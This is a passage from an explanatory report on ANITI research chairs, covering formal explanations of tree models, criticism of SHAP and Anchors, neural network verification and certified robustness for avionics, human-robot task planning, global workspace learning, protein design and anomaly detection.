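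ANITI (2023) illustrates the idea with a small decision tree that predicts whether someone will read a message. The person skips long messages, reads short ones that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if they know the author. For a short follow-up from a known author, the tree checks all three facts, and the chair's slide gives all three as the explanation. Only two are needed, because the person reads any short message from a known author, whether or not it starts a new thread. Neither of the two is enough alone, so the minimal explanation is "short, known author", and the slide's rule does not meet the chair's own definition.

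Larger trees contain more redundant checks. In a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, the chair found a path with 19 checks, at least ten of which were redundant. Using the whole path as an explanation can therefore make it needlessly long, even though people often recommend decision trees because anyone can read them.

To find a minimal set, a program starts with all the features and tries to remove them one by one. Each time, a logic solver checks whether any input matches v on the features that would remain but gets a different prediction. The program removes the feature only if no such input exists.

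The same method also identifies which changes would alter the prediction. In the example, making the message long or the author unknown would alter it, but changing the thread alone would not. A theorem links these changes to explanations: a set of features is a minimal explanation exactly when it includes at least one feature from every minimal change and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. Here the minimal changes are "length" and "author", so the explanation must contain both.

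For random forests, the formal method was faster on average than Anchors, the sampling tool, on all 21 data sets. One of these forests had more than 44,000 nodes. The formal method's average time per explanation ranged from 0.02 to 2.78 seconds, compared with 0.19 to 28.15 seconds for Anchors.

### The case against popular explanation tools

DeepLever also used its solvers to check explanations produced by other tools. *Logic-Based Explainability in AI* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes a test in which the tool Anchors explained that a model had classified a pit viper as a reptile because it had no hair, teeth or fins and produced no milk. The same is true of a toad in the training data, which the model classified as an amphibian. The table shows how often the features named by three tools were not enough to guarantee the prediction of a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of many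 small decision trees.

| Data set | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% |
| German (credit) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% |

Like Amgoud's tests, this one is strict, because a single exception, even one that would never occur in practice, makes an explanation incorrect. DeepLever's researchers acknowledged part of the problem and began work on ruling out meaningless inputs, but the toad was a real case from the data.

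Unlike Anchors, SHAP gives each feature a score. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players according to what each contributes. Here the players are the features, and the worth of a group of features is the model's average output when their values are fixed. DeepLever's objection is based on examples small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a model has three features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if either of the first two features is 1. If both are 0, it outputs 3 when the third feature is 0 and 0 when the third is 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1, and either of the first two features guarantees this whatever the third feature's value. Yet the SHAP scores are 0 for the first two features and −0.125 for the third.

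With no features fixed, the average output is 1.125. Fixing the third feature first lowers it to 0.75, which gives that feature its negative score. Fixing the first feature lowers the average from 1.125 to 1 when it is fixed first, but raises it from 0.75 to 1 when it is fixed straight after the third. Weighted by how often each order occurs, these two effects cancel out, and the same happens with the second feature.

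A defender of SHAP could object that 0, 1 and 3 are merely class labels here, so averaging them makes little sense. However, the same problem arises with a model that predicts a number. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) gives averages for such a model that again produce a score of zero for the first feature, even though fixing that feature alone brings the average to the predicted value of ½ and fixing the others as well does not change it. A stronger defence is that SHAP scores were only ever meant to show how features move the average output, not which features guarantee a decision. But this amounts to a warning against using SHAP to find out what a decision depended on, which is what many users want from it.

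In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva (2026) has since narrowed the criticism to the game that SHAP uses, not Shapley values themselves, and describes a replacement game based on whether a group of features suffices for the prediction. If a sufficient group counts as 1 and any other as 0, the first two features in the example get ½ each and the third gets nothing.

### How far the proofs reach

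Neural networks are much harder to explain formally than forests. In 2019 the solvers could handle networks of a few tens of neurons, and the average time per explanation was at most about five seconds on each of seven small data sets. By 2023 the chair could explain networks of a few hundred neurons, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. These networks have only five inputs, so each explanation took five solver queries. The slowest explanation took 13,739 units of time, presumably seconds, which would be almost four hours, and the solver still timed out on two of its five queries.

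The two results are not directly comparable because the explanations from 2019 hold for every possible input, while those from 2023 hold only for inputs within a set distance of the original. Marques-Silva wrote in 2026 that explanations that hold for every input had seen "no observable improvements" for neural networks since 2019. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from solving an easier problem, although the solution may be more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a little sensor noise could change a decision.

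DeepLever's 2023 slides advise against using explanations without formal guarantees in any high-risk or safety-critical system. Engineers can follow this advice and still explain a forest, but they would have no explanation for a large vision network, because the formal methods cannot handle one. Using a formal method also does not guarantee that its software is correct. Marques-Silva reports that publicly available logic-based explainers can contain bugs and that work on certifying them has only begun. He had moved to the University of Lleida in Spain by 2024.

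### Robustness by search and by design

An explanation limited to nearby inputs is closely related to robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change the output. ANITI's *DeepLever* (2019) set out how to check robustness by having a solver look for an input that lies within a distance ε of the original but that the model classifies differently. Any such input is an attack, and a proof that none exists shows that the model is robust at that point.

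In the ACAS Xu tests, an empty explanation meant that no feature had to be held fixed to keep the decision. This occurred at 2 of the 24 points tested with a distance of 0.1, and at 7 of 24 with a distance of 0.05.

Searching is slow, and it has to be repeated for every input. Theoretical guarantees are among the topics that Gratton and Redon listed for DEEL in 2024, and one way to obtain them is to limit a network's sensitivity when building it. Suppose the network produces a score f, deciding yes if the score is positive and no if it is negative, and suppose its output never changes faster than its input:

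|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ distance between x and y

Designers can ensure this by using only layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, because a chain of such layers cannot increase it either. If an input has a score of 0.4, an attacker has to lower the score to zero to flip the decision, which requires moving the input by at least 0.4. The score therefore certifies how large a perturbation the decision can withstand, without the need to run a solver.

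Limiting a network's sensitivity does not by itself make it less accurate. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its greatest sensitivity meets the limit and changes none of its decisions, though the certificates may become too small to be useful. Accuracy can suffer when designers want large certificates. If a "yes" example and a "no" example lie 0.6 apart, their scores can differ by at most 0.6, so they cannot both have a certificate of 0.4. Where the classes lie close together, a network trained to have wide margins may have to get some answers wrong.

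Both kinds of proof cover only changes that are small by the chosen measure of distance. Smoke or a reflection on wet tarmac may alter thousands of pixels at once, which is far more than the proofs allow for. A robust network can also give the same wrong answer for an image and all slightly altered versions of it.

### The mathematics of training

Several chairs worked on optimisation, the process by which a network learns. According to ANITI's plan, researchers did not understand why simple methods such as gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, work so well. Jérôme Bolte was to study whether and how quickly such methods converge, and how large the remaining error can be. Jean-Bernard Lasserre was to use polynomials to approximate problems with many local minima, where a method can settle on one that is not the best overall.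 His chair also covered the Christoffel function, a tool for detecting anomalies. Jérôme Renault was to apply game theory to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, and to autonomous systems that interact.

Gratton set the most specific target, which was to develop algorithms light enough to run on board and prove that they reach a "second-order stationary point". The slope is zero at any stationary point, but the point may be a saddle. The function x² − y², for example, is flat at the origin but decreases along y. At a second-order point, the surface doesn't curve downwards in any direction. Gratton also planned to use data assimilation, which updates a model's estimates as measurements arrive, so that learning would respect physical laws over time.

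Delahaye's chair was to automate parts of air traffic management and plan the paths of large numbers of drones, matching demand to the available airspace in real time. ANITI expected the main difficulty to be certifying the results for real aircraft.

### CertifEmbAI

Pagetti continues this work in CertifEmbAI, an industrial chair co-led with Mélanie Ducoffe and Adrien Gauffriau of Airbus. ANITI divides the chair's work into four challenges, which range from training a neural network to deploying it on a chip.

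The team first wants to account for the hardware and later verification during training, for instance by choosing layer types that run efficiently on the target processor and are quicker to verify. It then needs an exact way to describe the trained network, so that the version on board behaves the same as the trained one. Members of the chair are contributing to a safety profile for ONNX, a common file format for neural networks.

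The third challenge is verification. During the 3IA period, the researchers formally verified small networks. They are now trying to verify networks for computer vision tasks such as object detection, where an image supplies far more inputs than the five of ACAS Xu. Ducoffe is developing a verification tool called DECOMON. Because proofs may not cover everything, the researchers are also designing runtime monitors to keep a system within the conditions it was built for. Finally, the software has to run predictably on complex processors, so the chair has produced ACETONE, a program that turns a network into C code with predictable behaviour.

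Airbus is the main industrial partner. The four test cases are ACAS Xu, camera-based aircraft landing, emergency drone landing, and defence against hostile drones. For camera-based landing, the chair contributes to LARD, a data set for detecting runways during approach.

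## Collaborative AI: assistants, robots and design tools that work with people

In 2019, ANITI set three aims for its collaborative AI programme, which then focused on "assistants" for design, decisions and industrial processes. The first was to build assistants for people such as drivers, patients and bank customers, along with monitors that detect early signs of machine faults. The second was to build robots that can move and work among people. The third was to use AI to design products, from aircraft to proteins.

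The 2019 merger grouped a chair on protein design with one on brain signals, so the name "collaborative AI" suits some chairs better than others. Rachid Alami and Frédéric Dehais studied collaboration itself. Nicolas Mansard worked on movements that a robot needs before it can share a space with people, and Rufin VanRullen and Thomas Serre used knowledge of the brain to improve machine perception. The work of Louise Travé-Massuyès, Hélène Fargier and Thomas Schiex is collaborative only in the sense that any good tool is, because the human partner is mostly the person who uses the result, such as a maintenance engineer who receives a warning.

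### A robot that tracks what its partner knows

Alami's chair aimed for robots whose behaviour is "pertinent, legible and acceptable" to a human partner (Alami, Ingrand and colleagues, 2023, *ANITI Chair on Cognitive and Interactive Robotics*). This is difficult because a robot can plan its own actions but can only predict the person's.

In *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022) gave the robot two models, one of itself and one of its human partner, each with its own beliefs, tasks and possible actions. The planner breaks the shared task into smaller steps and adds a branch for every choice the person might make. In their example, a person and a robot cook pasta together. If the robot salts the water while the person is in the living room, the person does not know this and may add more salt. Earlier versions of the planner missed this problem because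 they assumed everyone notices every action.

The new planner updates its estimate of the person's beliefs only with what that person could have observed. Favier (2023), in *Task Planning for a Collaborative Robot*, compares this to the Sally and Anne test from child psychology, in which Anne moves an object while Sally is out of the room and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The robot intervenes only when a false belief would disrupt the task, either by correcting it in as few words as possible or by delaying its own action until the person can watch.

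A person may also know that something has happened without knowing what. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) addresses this case using three cubes and two boxes. A red cube and a yellow cube are on the main table, and a white cube is on another table. Each table's cubes must go together in a separate box. The person leaves to fetch the white cube while the robot keeps working.

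1. During the absence, the person can imagine seven outcomes. The robot may have moved nothing, put one of its two cubes in either box (four possibilities), or put both in either box (two possibilities). The planner keeps a list of such outcomes.
2. The person returns and sees that both cubes have gone, which rules out five of the seven.
3. If the boxes are transparent, a glance settles the matter. If they are opaque, two outcomes remain, and the person does not know which box should take the white cube.
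4. The planner expects the person to act only if the action is possible in every remaining outcome. The robot must therefore say which box it used or wait for the person to ask. Alternatively, it could have kept one cube back to place in the correct box in full view.

Shekhar and colleagues describe their experiments in two test domains as preliminary. The planner also assumes that the person understands the robot's abilities and tasks correctly and is mistaken only about the state of the world, but a newcomer on a factory floor may be wrong about all three.

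Both planners make the person and the robot take turns, although people working together rarely do. A further extension lets them act at the same time. At each step, the person can start, let the robot start or do nothing, and the robot adapts to that choice. *A Model of Concurrent and Compliant Human-Robot Joint Action* reports a user study in which participants liked this robot significantly more than one that always imposed its decisions. The study used a simulator rather than a physical robot.

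### Movement and mental load

A robot with arms and legs has to choose forces for dozens of joints while keeping its balance. Mansard's chair used predictive control, in which the robot computes the best movement for the next short period, carries out the first part, measures the result and computes again. The computation starts from a guess and improves it, so a poor guess can make it too slow or produce a bad movement. ANITI planned to solve this by computing a large collection of optimal movements in advance, so that the robot could retrieve a suitable one and adapt it to the situation.

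In 2021, Ewen Dantec, Mansard and colleagues tested such a "memory of motion" on Talos, a humanoid robot. The stored movements supplied the first guess, and the controller computed its response to each new measurement in less than 10 milliseconds. Talos reached for targets with its whole body, kept its balance under strong pushes and avoided an obstacle. The team described this as the first successful experiment of its kind on a humanoid controlled through the forces at its joints. The memory made the robot react faster, but the robot still needed an accurate model of its own body and contacts.

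Dehais's chair planned to detect a person's mental state from brain and body signals and shift tasks between the person and the machine accordingly. In a 2020 experiment by Caroline Chanel, Dehais and colleagues, participants worked with a robot to put out fires while dealing with other hazards. The researchers randomly switched the robot between manual and autonomous modes and recorded heart activity, eye movements and use of the controls. From these data, a classifier could tell high-scoring from low-scoring missions with a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

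More automation tended to help people who were doing badly and hinder those who were doing well. This supports adapting the robot to the person, but a wrong reading could take control away from someone who is coping. At 74% accuracy, such errors would be common. The experiment also did not reach the chair's goal, because it set the robot's mode at random instead of basing it on the participants' signals.

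Brain signals are harder to use outside the laboratory. In 2019, Dehais and colleagues fitted 22 pilots with six dry electrodes and recorded their brain activity in a real light aircraft, once while they flew it and once while they watched an instructor fly. A classifier using the frequencies in the continuous signal distinguished the two conditions about 70% of the time. When the team tried to use the brain's responses to individual sounds as well, the result was no better than chance.

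### A shared workspace for pictures and words

VanRullen's chair borrowed its main idea from global workspace theory, an account of the mind that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to this theory, specialised systems such as those for vision, language and memory compete to put information into a shared space of limited capacity, which then broadcasts it to all of them.

Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, built a simple version with two systems, one for images and one for text. They trained each system separately and then left it unchanged. Small networks called encoders carry information from each system into the workspace, and decoders carry it out again. The team trained these small networks towards four goals:

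- Translation: an image that enters the workspace should come out as the right description, and vice versa.
- Alignment: an image and its description should have nearly the same representation in the workspace.
- Half cycle: an image that enters the workspace and comes out as an image should be unchanged.
- Full cycle: an image translated into text and back should also be unchanged.

With e for an encoder, d for a decoder, and v and t for vision and text, the full cycle for an image x is:

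d_v(e_t(d_t(e_v(x)))) ≈ x

The first two goals require images paired with matching descriptions, which are expensive to collect. The two cycles need only images or only text, but they are not enough on their own. Suppose a program has to match the letters a, b and c to the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Any one-to-one matching, even a wrong one, brings each letter back to itself after a round trip. Once the program learns that a goes with 1 and c with 3, only the correct matching remains. A few pairs can therefore rule out many wrong matchings.

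Devillers and colleagues tested this on 500,000 small pictures, each showing a single coloured shape. When the descriptions were lists of numbers for properties such as position and colour, a model trained with cycles and 5,000 pairs translated about as well as one trained without cycles on 30,000 pairs. When the descriptions were in English, the model with cycles needed 4.5 times fewer pairs. In pictures of a simulated factory, it needed about seven times fewer pairs for lists of numbers and a little over four times fewer for English.

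Most of this reduction came from the cycles, since a model with cycles but no shared workspace also needed fewer pairs for translation. The workspace aligned the two kinds of input, which let a skill transfer from one to the other. The team trained classifiers to find the odd one out among three pictures, then tested them on three descriptions. Only those built on a workspace transferred well.

The same transfer worked for actions. In *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*, Maytié, Devillers and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot to reach a table in a factory using a list of numbers giving the positions of both. When they replaced the numbers with camera images, the robot performed about as well without further training. Switching from images to numbers also worked. The transfer still worked when the workspace had learned from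 only a quarter of the available pairs. A model trained only to align the two kinds of input, as OpenAI's CLIP is trained to align images and text, failed the test. One of the four researchers, Alexandre Arnold, works at Airbus.

### Networks that look where people look

An image classifier can be right for reasons a person would find strange, such as recognising a fish from the fingers of the angler holding it. Serre's chair set out to build vision systems that interpret images more like people do. ANITI expected these systems to be more reliable but thought they might perform worse than ordinary networks on some tasks.

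A 2022 study by Thomas Fel, Serre and colleagues suggests that this sacrifice is unnecessary. They compared 84 image classifiers with records of which parts of a picture people find useful for recognising an object. The more accurate classifiers tended to match the human records less closely. The team then trained networks with an added penalty, which for each picture measures the difference between the pixels that most affect the network's answer and the parts people find useful. These networks matched the human records more closely and also classified images more accurately.

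So the conflict between accuracy and human-like attention came from the way engineers usually train networks, and a different training method removed it. The method needs human attention maps for many pictures, which makes the data more expensive. Even a network that focuses on the same features as people may misinterpret them. For example, it could focus on a dog's ears, as a person would, and still misidentify the animal.

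### Searching for the best design

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and designing one with a certain shape means choosing one of 20 amino acids at each position. A chain of 100 positions has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Schiex's chair worked on such problems with toulbar2, a solver that can prove it has found the best answer.

The solver treats each position as a variable and looks for the choices that minimise a total energy:

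E = Σ Eᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Eᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the choice at position i, Eᵢ is the energy of that choice by itself, and Eᵢⱼ is the energy of the interaction between the choices at positions i and j. Low energy means a stable protein. The solver fixes the choices at some positions and calculates a lower limit on the energy of every completion. If that limit is above the energy of the best design found so far, it can discard all those completions without examining them.

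In 2015, before ANITI existed, David Simoncini, Schiex and colleagues used this approach to find provably optimal designs among as many as 10²³⁴ combinations of amino acids and their orientations. They compared the results with those of simulated annealing, a widely used random search method. In the worst case, all 1,000 runs of simulated annealing missed the optimum, and its designs could differ from the best one in more than 30% of their amino acids.

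The proof covers only the energy formula, which is an approximation, and it assumes that the protein's backbone is rigid. A design that is optimal according to the formula may therefore fail in the laboratory. At ANITI, Schiex wanted to improve the formula by learning from data. In 2023, Marianne Defresne, Sophie Barbe and Schiex presented a neural network that learns the energy terms from examples and passes them to an exact solver. The same architecture learned to solve Sudoku puzzles, including from pictures of the grids, and to design proteins. Because training does not use the solver, the method can handle large problems. A designer can also add requirements, such as a fixed amino acid at one position, without retraining the network.

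Fargier's chair worked on a related problem, searches that are too slow to repeat each time a user changes their mind. Knowledge compilation does the hard part of the search in advance. A carmaker, for example, could convert its rules about which options fit together into a structure that immediately shows a buyer which choices remain. Such structures can become very large, so ANITI planned to shrink them by removing options that nobody would prefer and merging those that are nearly the same.

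### Finding faults with the Christoffel function

Travé-Massuyès's chair combined two ways of diagnosing faults, one based on engineers' models of a machine and the other on its data. The chair's main results for 2022, as listed by ANITI, include methods for detecting anomalies in robotic arms, solar power plants and electronics for use in space. Another result was the use of the Christoffel function to find anomalies in sensor networks.

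This function came from Lasserre's chair in the certifiable AI programme. It gives each new reading x a score, which is high when x is unlike the normal readings:

score(x) = v(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ v(x)

The vector v(x) lists the powers of x up to a chosen degree. For degree 2 and a single sensor, its entries are 1, x and x². The superscript T turns this column into a row. Each cell of the matrix M is the product of two entries of v, averaged over all normal readings. M⁻¹ is the inverse of M.

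Suppose a motor normally turns at two or three revolutions per second in either direction, so that the normal readings are −3, −2, 2 and 3. The average of x² is then 6.5 and the average of x⁴ is 48.5, while the averages of x and x³ are zero. This gives:

M = [1, 0, 6.5; 0, 6.5, 0; 6.5, 0, 48.5]

score(x) = x²/6.5 + (x⁴ − 13x² + 48.5)/6.25

| Reading | Score | State of the motor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or −2 | 2.6 | normal |
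| 3 or −3 | 3.4 | normal |
| 0 | 7.8 | stalled |
| 5 | 59.6 | far too fast |

The average score of the normal readings always equals the number of entries in v, here 3, so engineers can compare other scores with it. The stalled motor's reading of 0 is exactly the average of the normal readings, so a method that measured only the distance from the average would rate it as the most normal reading of all. This happens with degree 1, where a reading of 0 gets the lowest possible score. With degree 2, the score can detect the gap between the two groups.

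M stays the same size however many readings the program has processed, and the program can update it as new ones arrive, so the method suits machines that send data continuously. But M grows steeply with the number of sensors. With ten sensors and degree 4, v has 1,001 entries and M has just over a million cells. A high score shows only that a reading is unusual. An engineer, or a model of the machine, still has to work out whether anything is broken, and the other half of the chair's work addresses this problem.

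### The cobot chair after 2024

C3PO ("Cobots with Conversation, Cognition & Perception"), one of the "synergy" chairs that ANITI selected in 2024, combines several of these lines of research and runs until 2028. VanRullen leads it with Serre, the linguist Nicholas Asher and the roboticist Olivier Stasse, and ANITI also lists Mansard as a member. The chair's subject falls within the IndustryXAI programme.

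The chair starts from VanRullen's (2024) argument, in *C3PO = Language + Vision + Robotics*, that a language model learns what "chocolate" means from the words around it, while a person also connects the word with a taste, a colour and a feel. Engineers have since attached cameras and other inputs to language models, but VanRullen thinks this order is backwards and that language should be built on perception and action. One objection is that large models already describe pictures and follow spoken instructions well, however they understand them. The stronger argument for C3PO is practical, because these models learn from billions of examples, and a factory that wants to link a robot's sensors to its movements will never have that many.

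Results since 2024 come from VanRullen's team. In *Multimodal Dreaming*, Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025) combined the workspace with a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. The agent can practise on these predictions, or "dream", so it needs less experience of the real environment. The task was to move a shape to the centre of a picture and turn it to point upwards. The table shows how many steps in the environment each method took to reach 75% of the best score. PPO is a standard trial-and-error learning method, and Dreamer is an established method that uses a world model.

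| Method | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| PPO with images only | just under 1,000,000 |
| PPO with images and numerical data | 400,000 |
| PPO with the workspace | 200,000 |
| Dreamer | 200,000 |
| Dreamer with the workspace | 20,000 |

The tenfold gain doesn't count the data that the team used to train the workspace beforehand. The final score was also slightly below that of the original Dreamer, and the team tested the method in only one simple environment. The method was also more robust to missing inputs. When the researchers removed either the images or the numerical data, only the agents with a workspace could still do the task. But the researchers set the workspace to ignore the missing input, while a robot with a dirty camera would have to detect the problem on its own.

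Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026) addressed this weakness in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*. Their program first mixes all the inputs equally, then compares each one with the mixture and gives more weight to those that seem reliable. On the pictures of shapes, this step required training only 4,544 parameters, compared with 92,578 and 113,340 for two rival systems. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its workspace and classifiers had already been trained, while the rivals learned everything together.

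The better evidence is that the skill transferred to conditions not seen in training. In one test, the team kept one of three inputs noisy throughout training, which encouraged the program to ignore it. When that input later became the only clean one, accuracy fell by less than 5%. Competing methods did much worse, even though the researchers had retrained those methods' classifiers for the new conditions.

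Both papers acknowledge ANITI's support, but neither mentions C3PO, and the 2025 one credits a chair under the 2019 grant. Neither involved a physical robot or a conversation. ANITI's goals for the chair include robots that understand simple orders in a factory and, later, cobots for airport traffic management, single-pilot flights and elderly care. A first step towards the factory goal is COCOPIL, a project between PAL Robotics, the maker of Talos, Airbus, ANITI and the software company Linagora. The partners want cobots to learn assembly, logistics and maintenance tasks in the aerospace industry from spoken instructions.
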